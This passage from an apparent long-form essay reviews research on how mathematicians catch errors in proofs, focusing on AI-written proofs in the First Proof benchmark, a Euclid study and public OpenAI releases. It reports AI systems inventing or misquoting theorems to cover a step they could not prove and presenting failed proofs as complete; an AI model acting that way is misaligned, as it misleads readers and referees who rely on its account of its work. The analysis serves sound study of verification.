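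*Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) tracked mathematicians' eyes as they read whole research papers and individual proofs within them, in case the earlier proofs had been too short to need an overview. It again found no evidence of skimming. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences in eye movements between reading a proof to judge it and reading it to understand it. This counts against the possibility that people had been describing how they read to understand a proof.

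These results are a reason for caution about experts' own accounts of their checks. Chess players and doctors also make good judgements without being able to explain reliably how they make them. The results suggest that training a person or a program to copy what experts say they do may leave out what makes experts good at it. The eye-tracking results do not refute the smell test, however, because a mathematician could form an overall impression while reading in the normal order, and someone who spends eight to ten hours on a referee's report may behave differently from a volunteer in front of a screen.

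### Disagreement among experts

Mathematicians agree about proofs much more than scholars in most fields agree about arguments. Selden and Selden wrote from experience that if two mathematicians disagree about a proof, they will go through it together and either agree on an expanded version or find a mistake that neither can fix. But the lower half of the table shows considerable disagreement about arguments only a few lines long.

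The proof that relies on an unstated theorem goes straight from "n × n is divisible by 3" to "n is divisible by 3". This step is valid because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. All eight of Weber's participants noticed that the proof needed this fact, but they disagreed about whether the student was allowed to leave it out. Five rejected the proof, two accepted it, and one said that it depended on what the student had already learned.

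Some of the objections to the proof by contradiction were about style. Selden and Selden regard it as a correct proof that the student could have written more clearly. One of the five mathematicians who rejected it in the 2012 study complained that the ingredients were there but in the wrong order. Read strictly, the proof also leaves out n = 1 and n = 2, because the student says that 3k is positive and then considers only 3k + 1 and 3k + 2. Both cases are trivial to add. If the proof counts as correct, six of the 20 mathematicians in the two studies wrongly rejected it, a false alarm rate of 30%.

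The argument about the integral of 1/x is more interesting mathematically. The usual rule says that the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant, but this fails for k = −1 because it requires dividing by zero. The argument sets the constant to −1/(k + 1), so the formula becomes (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1). As k approaches −1, this approaches the correct answer, ln x, the natural logarithm of x. A test case supports this result, since the formula gives 0.696 for x = 2 and k = −0.99, and ln 2 is 0.693.

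The mathematicians split six to six. One suspected that the argument worked, but could not tell how the author defined the logarithm and the exponential function, or what had already been proved about them. Another thought the argument was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". The argument also assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is true here but not always.

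Such a split could mean that half of the mathematicians had missed a problem, or that they had different ideas of how much a proof may leave out. To explore this, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge an argument from undergraduate calculus. These mathematicians also disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and people who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, most did not change their minds.

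That last result is hard to explain as a simple oversight. Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians today do not share a single standard of validity. The sample is large for this kind of research, but everyone judged the same argument, so the study cannot show how often such disagreements occur. People may also be reluctant to withdraw a verdict they have just given.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, report more reassuring results. They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The participants strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that others might judge them differently.

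The two results are compatible, because mathematicians can agree on what counts as a legitimate method and still disagree about how much detail a particular argument needs. They seem to agree most about conventional proofs and blatant errors, and least about gaps, which are the more common complaint in refereeing. A more flexible scale does not remove the disagreement. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), professors scored students' proofs out of ten, and their scores differed by at least three points on several proofs, even though they all valued logical correctness and clarity.

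This kind of disagreement makes a measured detection rate depend on the researcher's own judgement of what counts as an error. If the researcher decides in advance that the argument about the integral is invalid, then half of the 12 mathematicians missed an error. If the researcher decides that it is valid, the other half raised a false alarm, even though the mathematicians' answers are the same in both cases.

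### AI-written proofs

None of the studies described so far used AI-written text. As of early December 2026, no published controlled experiment appears to have measured how well mathematicians find errors in AI-written proofs. Experts have judged many such proofs, but usually to test the AI systems.

*RMA* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for research mathematics, contains the closest thing to a controlled study of the experts. Mathematicians judged solutions to First Proof problems within their own fields. At least three assessed each problem independently, without knowing which system had written the solution, and they were instructed to report uncertainty instead of guessing. A solution counted as correct if all of its assigned experts accepted it, incorrect if they all rejected it, and inconclusive otherwise.

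This design prevents the experts from influencing each other and hides any reputation a system may have. But the experts' verdicts also determine which solutions count as correct, so they cannot reveal an error that every expert missed. The unanimity rule would also leave many borderline proofs undecided. Three of the 12 Loughborough mathematicians, picked at random, would all agree on the argument about the integral only 18% of the time and on the proof by contradiction 20% of the time.

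Other projects also use expert verdicts as an answer key. Abouzaid and colleagues did so when they turned First Proof into a benchmark. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), human graders judged 43% of the more than 5,000 AI-written proofs in the Open Proof Corpus to be correct. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) assessed proofs that people had submitted for a collection of mathematical problems, many with the help of AI, and used experts' verdicts to measure how well an automatic checker performs. If the checker found a real error that the expert had missed, this method would count it as a false alarm.

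Some experiments do have an independent answer key, but they involve students and much easier problems. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports an experiment with 129 undergraduates, 125 of whom were included in the analysis. Each student read ten AI-generated solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers had planted errors in some of the solutions. They compared four ways of displaying the solutions. Because they assigned the displays at random and knew where the errors were, they could measure how each display affected the students' ability to find them.

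In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), university students judged AI-written answers and their justifications. To take part, they first had to pass a test of the same skill by correctly judging the answers to one school-level problem and at least four of five competition-style problems. This excluded people who could not follow the mathematics, but it also meant that the participants were already better than average at spotting faulty AI answers.

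These student experiments can measure a detection rate because other people have already identified the wrong answers. But the students lack the specialised knowledge that Weber's mathematicians used to choose examples and fill in missing reasons. An experiment could measure mathematicians' detection rate by giving them AI-written proofs in which other experts have already confirmed an error, mixed with correct proofs on similar topics. Adding human-written proofs would show whether the same mathematicians do worse on AI-written ones.

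## What expert referees found wrong in AI-written proofs

The most detailed evidence of how AI systems go wrong in research mathematics comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems they have solved but not yet published. After an informal trial in February 2026, the organisers ran a second batch of ten problems themselves and recruited about 30 specialists to referee the results. In June they published the AI-written solutions with the referees' reports, so anyone can see what was wrong with a failed proof and sometimes how the referees could tell.

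### How First Proof graded the solutions

Abouzaid and colleagues tested four systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received each problem once, with a short prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and Moonshot, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), also relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. They produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers stopped ProofCouncil on one problem (*ProofCouncil*, 2026).

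Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it, and gave it one of four grades. "Essentially flawless" allowed only disagreements about style. "Minor revisions" meant a few easily corrected errors, and "major revisions" meant a flaw that would take significant work to fix. Referees rejected a solution if they saw no clear way to save its strategy. The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution and counted the top two grades as a pass.

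A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions, so the editors gave referees a rule for telling minor revisions from major ones. A referee who found an error or gap had to imagine handing it to a mathematician who knew the field. If the referee would trust that person's correction without reviewing it, the revisions were minor; if somebody would have to check the correction, they were major. Referees could not rate a correct, comprehensible solution below minor revisions for bad writing or citations alone. The rule is probably as precise as such a rule can be, but Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, still called the threshold "somewhat murky".

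The verdicts were:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Altogether, 17 solutions passed and 22 failed. For nine of the 17 that passed, at least one referee still asked for a mathematical correction, according to the full list of referee recommendations in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

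The referees agreed far more than the mathematicians who split six to six over the integral of 1/x. On 38 of the 39 solutions, they all agreed on whether the solution should pass. The exception was a solution by Moonshot that was correct but far too long and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Judging the writing separately from correctness probably helped, since many disagreements in the earlier studies were about style or missing detail. The referees also worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the editors told them to reach their own judgements.

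The referees may all have missed some errors. Each had about three solutions to judge, some as long as 12 pages, mostly during a two-day meeting, whereas Greiffenhagen's interviewees spend eight to ten hours on a single paper. Several other models had already failed all ten problems in preliminary tests, so the set was harder for AI than a random sample of research problems would have been. The rate of 22 out of 39 is therefore not a general error rate for AI proofs.

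### Where the failed proofs broke

The referees repeatedly found that the systems handled the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. One solution by Moonshot, for example, justified the identity (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. For key claims, the systems sometimes wrote that the claim followed from "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain it. The referees found that all four solutions to a topology problem gave unnecessary detail about textbook facts but omitted some of the less standard arguments.

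The editors' summaries make it possible to sort the 22 failures by their main fault. The division is rough, because several solutions had more than one:

| Main fault | Failed solutions |
|---|---|
| A decisive step or definition rests on a source that does not supply it | 8 |
| The solution is openly incomplete | 5 |
| A decisive step has no adequate argument | 3 |
| The solution argues for a wrong answer | 3 |
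| The solution addresses a different or weaker question | 2 |
| False inequalities at the start | 1 |

In half of the failures, the system had either credited a decisive step to somebody else or not properly justified it. These are mostly gaps, which are also the fault that journal editors see most often. Unsupported sentences in human manuscripts usually look unsupported, but when the system adds a citation, the step looks as if somebody has already proved it.

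All five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures belong in the top row of the table. This may be partly because OpenAI asked the model for complete proofs or careful citations for every intermediate statement, and told it "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that cannot prove the hardest step can only satisfy those instructions by citing a source for it.

On two problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro can be compared with harnesses that used the same model. On the geometry problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result, whereas ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that does not exist. On a problem about random processes, Moonshot acknowledged that it had not established the conditions it needed, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro misquoted a theorem. GPT-5.5 Pro could therefore give an honest partial answer when the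 software around it allowed one. This comparison is only suggestive, because the harnesses differ from the plain model in many other ways and nobody ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without the instruction.

Most of the 22 failed solutions across all four systems gave the reader no warning that they had failed. Five (23%) were openly incomplete, though one of these was still presented as a full proof. Such warnings were rarer in the Open Proof Corpus, where fewer than 7% of incorrect solutions included an admission of failure.

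Bad citations were a useful but far from reliable warning sign. The referees flagged a wrong, irrelevant or invented citation in at least ten of the 22 failed solutions and in three of the 17 that passed, so a failed solution was about two and a half times as likely to contain one. This ratio somewhat overstates the sign's value, because in several cases the bad citation was itself the reason the solution failed. Bad citations did less damage in the passing solutions. One solution credited a smooth construction of a paper Möbius band to Michael Sadowsky, whose 1930s version was not fully smooth, an error a reader can fix by changing the reference.

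Missing citations were an even weaker sign of error. Three systems correctly solved a problem by Richard Schwartz, all by adapting his published proof of a closely related theorem. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Referees considered this close to plagiarism, but a proof borrowed from a correct paper is more likely to be right than one the system invented.

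### How the referees could tell

The reports show what kind of check established an error, which varied with the kind of error. They rarely explain what first made a referee suspicious.

The referees found a counterexample to a comparison lemma in Moonshot's solution to the shareholder problem. The system had used the lemma to try to reduce all possible divisions of the shares to simpler cases. The referees also checked the sources that Moonshot had cited for this lemma and for another one, and neither result seemed to be there. The counterexample is the stronger finding because it proves the lemma false, while a missing source leaves open whether the lemma is true.

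ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem for the box problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an article by Larry Guth, who had also set the problem. Discovering this required no mathematics, because a look at the article shows that it contains no such statement. The invented theorem was essentially what the system had been asked to prove. One referee remarked that the system then "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". Even a reader without access to the article had reason to be suspicious, because it would be odd for a problem to need solving if a published proposition already settled it.

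The misquoted theorem was much harder to catch. The problem, from Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti, concerns a quantity that spreads out like heat while random noise disturbs it. The question was whether this process can have more than one invariant distribution. A distribution is invariant if a process that starts with it keeps it forever. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a theorem that holds from almost every starting point, but quoted it as holding from every one. Here "almost every" means that the exceptions together have probability zero under the invariant distribution in question.

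A coin that nobody ever touches shows why the difference invalidates the proof. "Always heads" is an invariant distribution, and so is "always tails". Suppose someone knows about "always heads" and checks the coin's behaviour from almost every starting position, as measured by that distribution. They only have to check heads, because tails has probability zero, and from heads everything looks as expected. They never check tails, where the second invariant distribution is. A result that holds only almost everywhere therefore cannot rule out a second distribution, which the proof had to do.

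The system had labeled the stronger property the "key point" of its argument. Abouzaid and colleagues thought the error would be hard for a non-expert to isolate. An expert who knows the cited theorem can quickly spot the missing "almost", but one who doesn't has to look up the theorem and compare its exact wording with how the proof uses it. The error is a clear example of the overstated citations Daniel Litt had warned about in Scientific American.

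On a problem about matroids (abstract structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra), the referees found that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution lacked the crucial step. The solution was "generally lucid and readable" and covered easy material at length, but in place of that step it had a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and to important books with no bearing on the claim. No test case could have exposed the gap, because the paragraph didn't state anything definite enough to test. To find it, the referees had to know which step was hard and notice that the solution didn't prove it.

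ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem was harder to judge. It cited two sources for the decisive fact, but one covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. Finding this gap took the referees far less effort than deciding how serious it was. They spent a lot of time trying to prove the fact themselves, and came to think that it is probably true but that a proof would require substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

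Quick content checks settled only a few cases outright. Among them were Moonshot's lemma, which has a counterexample, and Momus's inequalities, whose two sides grow at different rates when the boxes are enlarged. Three other failed proofs reached a wrong answer, which the referees could recognise because the problems' authors already knew the right one. A reader of an AI-written solution to an open problem has no known answer to compare it with. In most of the remaining cases, a reader would have had to find the step on which the whole proof depends and ask for a proof of that step or open the source cited for it.

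ProofCouncil's proof in computability theory passed, even though a referee called its summary of the strategy "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description" of the argument. The technical details were all correct and did not depend on the summary. Mathematicians who take the shortcut of judging a paper by its overall plan might have wrongly rejected the proof, because they reasonably expect authors to understand their own proofs.

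### When a wrong proof costs marks

In the second batch, a wrong proof scored no worse than a blank page, so submitting one carried no penalty. The organisers changed this for the third batch, released on 14 October 2026. According to First Proof (2026), they wanted systems to give no answer rather than an incorrect one. Thirty specialists scored each solution separately for correctness, exposition and attribution, on a scale from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that an incorrect solution could receive a negative score for correctness, whereas a blank or openly partial result received zero.

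If a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the solution is more than 50% likely to be right. A system must be able to roughly estimate its own reliability to benefit from this scoring. The penalty also accounts for the time referees spend reading a wrong proof, which they would not spend if the system submitted nothing. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett after the second batch that grading an AI solution was "kind of a painful, thankless task".

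First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems. Staff at AI companies built two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Siege, a harness. A solution passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5, which allowed for minor, easily corrected errors.

| System | Main model | Problems attempted | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
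| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues report that Siege declined five problems and scored zero on each. It passed fewer problems than MerLean, but only two of its solutions fell below the threshold, compared with six of MerLean's. Someone who has to read everything a system produces might well prefer Siege. Its answers were not especially reliable, though. It passed three of the five problems it attempted, while GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten and passed seven. With so few problems, that difference means little.

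Still, this is a change from 2025, when models tested on IMProofBench, an earlier collection of research-level proof problems, almost never abstained, and 10% of their solutions showed fundamental misunderstandings. Those models are now obsolete, and the problems and grading were different, so the 10% is mainly of historical interest. The difference in abstention is more interesting, because Siege shows that a current system can leave a problem unanswered when a wrong answer is penalized. Humanize was subject to the same penalty, but all its submissions contained major errors.

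ProofCouncil's passes rose from six to nine, but this doesn't show that its error rate fell, because the problems and the scoring both changed. ProofCouncil also lost a problem to server errors in June. Still, the frontier systems clearly did well. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, and GPT-6 Astra, the model ProofCouncil is based on, solved the one that ProofCouncil missed.

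Citations remained weaker than the mathematics. Referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Since GPT-6 Astra passed seven problems, at least three of its correct solutions had inadequate citations. A reader who had learned in June to distrust badly referenced proofs would have wrongly doubted those solutions in October.

### Errors in proofs of Euclid

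First Proof contains a small number of hard problems. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead tested AI models on many old theorems with known proofs. The models had to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a few assumptions. For each proposition, the model received the statement and the definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions it could cite. It did not receive Euclid's proof, although it had almost certainly seen versions of it in training.

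Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proofs for the whole book three times, 1,395 proofs in total. An AI judge flagged 29 as wrong, and two of the researchers, both with mathematical training, confirmed 26 of them. That is an error rate of 1.9%, or between seven and ten errors per run. In the three false alarms, Euclid proves a result about cubes in addition to the statement about squares, and the judge wrongly treated the omission of cubes as a missing case.

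The true rate may be higher. The judge accepted any proof unless it could document a specific fault. The researchers reviewed only 18 of the accepted proofs and found no errors, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%. All 18 came from the group that took a different route from Euclid's, so nobody with mathematical training systematically checked the larger group that followed him more closely.

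Eleven of the 26 confirmed errors were spatial contradictions. Each step seemed sound alone, but together the steps placed points or lines in positions that cannot occur together, such as a point inside a circle at one stage and outside it at another. The judge missed these errors when it checked the logic and found them only in a separate audit of the geometry. They are global errors in the sense used above, and drawing the figure is a natural sanity check for them.

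The errors Li and colleagues report seem to cluster on certain propositions. Four propositions failed twice, accounting for eight of the 26 errors. If the errors had fallen on propositions at random, about 0.5 propositions would be expected to fail twice. Li and colleagues call the errors incidental because no proposition failed in all three runs, but three failures would have been extremely unlikely under pure chance, so their absence is weak evidence that chance was at work.

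The difficulty of the propositions probably explains much of the repetition. Euclid's proofs of the propositions that Opus 4.6 got wrong average 755 words in English translation, compared with 314 for the whole book. A second attempt by the same model is therefore a less independent check than it looks, particularly on hard material. But Opus 4.6 eventually produced an acceptable proof in all 26 cases once the researchers told it what the error was.

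The judge found no errors in one run each by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If these models had made errors at the same rate as Opus 4.6, and the judge had been equally able to detect them, the chance of finding none in 465 proofs would have been about one in 6,300. So they almost certainly make fewer errors than Opus 4.6 of the kinds the judge can detect. But no expert checked their proofs, which might contain errors of a kind the judge misses.

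### A different style, and what it hides

Li and colleagues mainly studied style. They compared the lists of what each proof cites using Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. The average similarity was 0.68 between two runs of Opus 4.6 and 0.37 between a run and the human text. About 40% of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human ones. For example, the human proof of Proposition 5.18 argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions, while the AI proof works forward from the definition of proportion.

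The researchers call this "building from the ground up", and it seems hard to change. In an extra experiment with GPT-6 Astra, telling the model to prefer established propositions had a negligible effect. More than 47% of GPT-6 Astra's citations were to foundations rather than theorems, which made them even less like the human citations in this respect than Opus 4.6's were. The judge still found no errors in GPT-6 Astra's proofs, so an unusual style is poor evidence that a proof is wrong.

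In First Proof, by contrast, the systems relied too heavily on other people's results. My guess is that models write out everything they can derive and cite a result when they can't. In the Euclid study they could derive nearly everything, and an automatic check rejected any citation of a later proposition. In First Proof they could cite the whole literature and had a step they couldn't prove. This explanation would also account for the excess detail in the easy parts of both sets of proofs.

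A reader may be able to use the amount of detail in a proof to decide where to look for errors. Many of the failed First Proof solutions still showed where the argument was difficult, although Tao fears that AI polish hides this. They gave little detail at the hard step, where a human author usually gives more. A reader who, like Greiffenhagen's editor, distrusted sudden changes in the level of detail would have looked in the right place. That habit would not have helped with the misquoted theorem, which the system had openly presented as important.

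### Are the errors inhuman?

Tao and Abouzaid both had the impression that AI systems make mistakes no trained person would make. A few failures in the second batch fit that description. One is the invented theorem credited to the man who set the problem. In another, Momus proposed evaluating a "ring at a vector space", which makes no mathematical sense. For a problem about operator algebras, Momus used a plainly wrong definition of the central concept and justified it with a paper that predates any definition of that concept for the objects in the problem. The mismatched inequalities might also count, though people make mistakes with units too.

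That makes three or four of the 22 failures, and all but one came from Momus. Its developers reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted parts of the run, so these oddities may not be typical even of that system. Most errors from the systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro were of kinds that people also make. A tired specialist could read "almost everywhere" as "everywhere". Deolalikar's proof of P ≠ NP also relied on results that he had applied more widely than they allow. Mathematicians sometimes assume that a plausible fact must be somewhere in the literature, as ProofCouncil did with the matroid problem. Spatial contradictions like those in the Euclid proofs have long appeared in human work too. A well-known false proof that every triangle is isosceles places a point inside the triangle when it belongs outside.

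The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the claim. The AI systems' errors are largely of the same kinds as human ones, but they seem to appear alongside different work. It would be strange for a person to write several pages of careful, correct mathematics and then cite a proposition that doesn't exist, from a paper any referee could open. A human author skilled enough to write those pages would normally know that the invented proposition contained the whole difficulty of the proof.

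We would expect anyone to make errors at the hardest step, and the flaw in Wiles's first proof was also at a crucial point. The AI solutions are more distinctive for the steps around the error than for the error's location. Those steps were justified so thoroughly that a reader who checked a few at random would have found nothing wrong. Spot checks work best when errors are spread evenly through a text, but here they were concentrated in the part with the fewest words.

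The most important difference may turn out to be that the same errors recur. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot, which was built on the same model, failed the shareholder problem in almost the same way. Both relied on a comparison lemma and an estimate for simple cases, and both credited the two results to sources that do not contain them. Three systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, and on seven of the nine problems that all three attempted, they either all passed or all failed. Some of that agreement must come from the problems being easy or hard for everyone, but that does not easily explain the matching lemmas. Thousands of users of one model can easily receive the same wrong argument and mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

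### The comparison nobody has made

All of these contrasts between AI and human errors lack a proper human baseline. Evidence about errors in human research papers comes mainly from editors' recollections and famous cases such as Wiles's, which don't show how often each kind of error occurs. First Proof could have fixed this by giving its referees human proofs of the same ten problems, mixed in with the AI proofs and with nothing to show which were which.

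The human proofs were reviewed differently. Before the test, a single referee suggested by the problem's author checked each one for clarity and correctness, and some authors revised their solutions in response. So the human proofs also had faults, but the published results do not include a count of them by the same four grades. The June referees knew that every proof they read came from an AI system. That could have made them quicker to suspect a citation, or to call a strange step a hallucination when they would have asked a colleague to explain it.

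Adding the authors' finished solutions would not make the comparison fair, because the authors had weeks or months to find and polish them. In a better test, other specialists would attempt the same problems from scratch, under a deadline, and submit whatever they had. This would probably take a lot of their time. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on their problem, and Schwartz estimated that someone who did not know his earlier proof might need years for his. Easier problems would make the test practical, but the errors might then be more like those in the Euclid study than those in research-level proofs.

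Researchers would also need to know which errors the referees missed, especially since the June verdicts have already served as an answer key for AI graders. Formalising the 17 passing solutions would reveal some of these errors, as long as the formal proofs followed the written arguments closely instead of finding new ones. To learn whether sanity checks work on AI proofs, the organisers could ask each referee to record the first thing that looked wrong, how long it took to notice, and what settled the matter. This would take little extra work in the next batch, which First Proof plans for January 2027.

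## How errors in published AI results were caught, and when experts doubted correct ones

When an AI company announces a mathematical result, anyone can look for a mistake in it. The resulting public cases show in some detail how people found errors, or wrongly believed they had, but not how often either happens.

### Errors that readers caught

In First Proof's informal trial, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems on 5 February 2026 and released their own solutions on 14 February. OpenAI published its attempts the same day, after a week of mathematicians giving feedback to its newest internal models. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six of the ten solutions had "a high chance of being correct". That day, Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that mathematicians had already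 pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

On 20 February OpenAI published a fuller statement, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), in which it accepted that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) cite this statement as a precedent in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, because criticism from experts and the wider community had changed OpenAI's mind in less than a week about one attempt it first considered likely correct. The critics could compare OpenAI's attempts with the authors' own proofs, which readers of a new theorem usually cannot do.

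One failure out of six fits the forecast fairly well, since you would expect about one to fail if each solution had an 85% chance of being right. In the First Proof team's own tests, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. Howlett called most of the outside submissions "very convincing nonsense".

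The next case involved a much stronger model. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had posted the day before. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. One of the three dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

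It is unclear who noticed the wrong sign, or whether they found it by following the calculation or by trying the construction on an example. A smell test would probably have missed it, because a wrong sign does not affect a paper's plan or its prose. A wrong sign is often easy to fix, but this one mattered enough that OpenAI withdrew the papers instead of correcting them.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October. They consider this normal for frontier research. If each repair was to a different manuscript, OpenAI had withdrawn or repaired 17 of the 722, or 2.4%, within four days. The true share with errors is probably higher, because hardly anyone could have read a long manuscript closely by then.

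Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, came with a complete Lean certificate, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The Xena post's larger count of 290 includes results whose code leaves out the main theorem. OpenAI had promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formalisations as it obtained them. It also warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science papers.

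The two dependent papers show how one local error can spread through a release whose results build on each other. OpenAI's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers is a more important example of such dependence, although nobody has reported an error in it. The problem asks whether a single algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed on 10 October. If each of the three papers independently had a 2.4% chance of needing a repair or withdrawal, the chance that at least one did would be about 7%.

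In an older, simpler case from October 2025, an OpenAI vice president wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. The executive deleted the post, and Landymore treated the episode as an embarrassment for the company in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. Checking the mathematics could not have caught this mistake, because the announcement would be wrong even if every proof were correct. The person best placed to catch it was somebody who knew the history of the problems.

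### Objections that turned out to be wrong

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki organised a public audit of the written proofs, and in their own assessment of one chapter they initially reported a serious error.

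That chapter is about playing many copies of a game at once, when the players may share quantum resources. The question is how quickly the chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. One lemma considers a set D of copies and assumes that the players have won all of them, an event called W_D. It then looks at the average chance that they fail in one of the remaining copies. With n copies in total, and a bar over Wᵢ to mean that the players do not win copy i, the condition is

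(1 / (n − |D|)) × Σ P(W̅ᵢ | W_D) > δ

where the sum runs over the copies outside D and δ is a small positive number. A program that extracted the text from the PDF lost the bar. The condition then seemed to say that the average chance of success was above δ, which is nearly the opposite.

A simple test case shows why this looked like a real error. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the players are certain to win every remaining copy. They don't meet the manuscript's condition because their chance of failure is 0, but they do meet the altered condition because their chance of success is 1. An argument that uses the altered condition to show that adding another copy makes a complete win less likely would fail for these players, since adding a copy they always win doesn't change their chance of a complete win. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the objection was plausible for the altered formula and could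 support a counterexample to it.

They found their mistake when they looked at the typeset manuscript, a check that required no mathematics. On 25 August, 24 days after OpenAI's announcement, they withdrew the objection in a revised assessment. A counterexample refutes only the statement the reader tested, so it is worth comparing that statement with the original before announcing an error. Anyone who pastes a PDF into a language model and asks for mistakes also risks testing a statement that differs from the original.

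The Lean certificate could have made the reviewers doubt their objection more, but it could not have shown whether the objection was right, because Lean had not checked the written proof.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite final answer. The model got 49 right. Graders had first marked several of those answers wrong because the human solutions they used for grading contained errors, which the model had found.

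Comparing an answer with a known one is usually a very good check, but it becomes less informative when the system makes fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the answer key. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of problems and the key on 4%, independently. In about two thirds of their disagreements, the key is wrong and the model is right. A grader who always sides with the key will therefore be wrong in most disagreements, even though the key is 96% accurate. The 4% is invented, but the same thing happens whenever the key has the higher error rate.

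Past benchmark scores may also be misleading. If nobody rechecked the answers marked wrong, a strong model's measured error rate may consist largely of errors in the answer key. Rechecking only those answers introduces a bias, because it can raise the score but never lower it. Graders would also need to recheck some of the answers that matched the key, in case both were wrong.

In another public case, missing references were a misleading sign of error. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) quotes the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, who was concerned that the paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. Her concern was about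 credit, and the result was correct.

### What the audit of the August results covers

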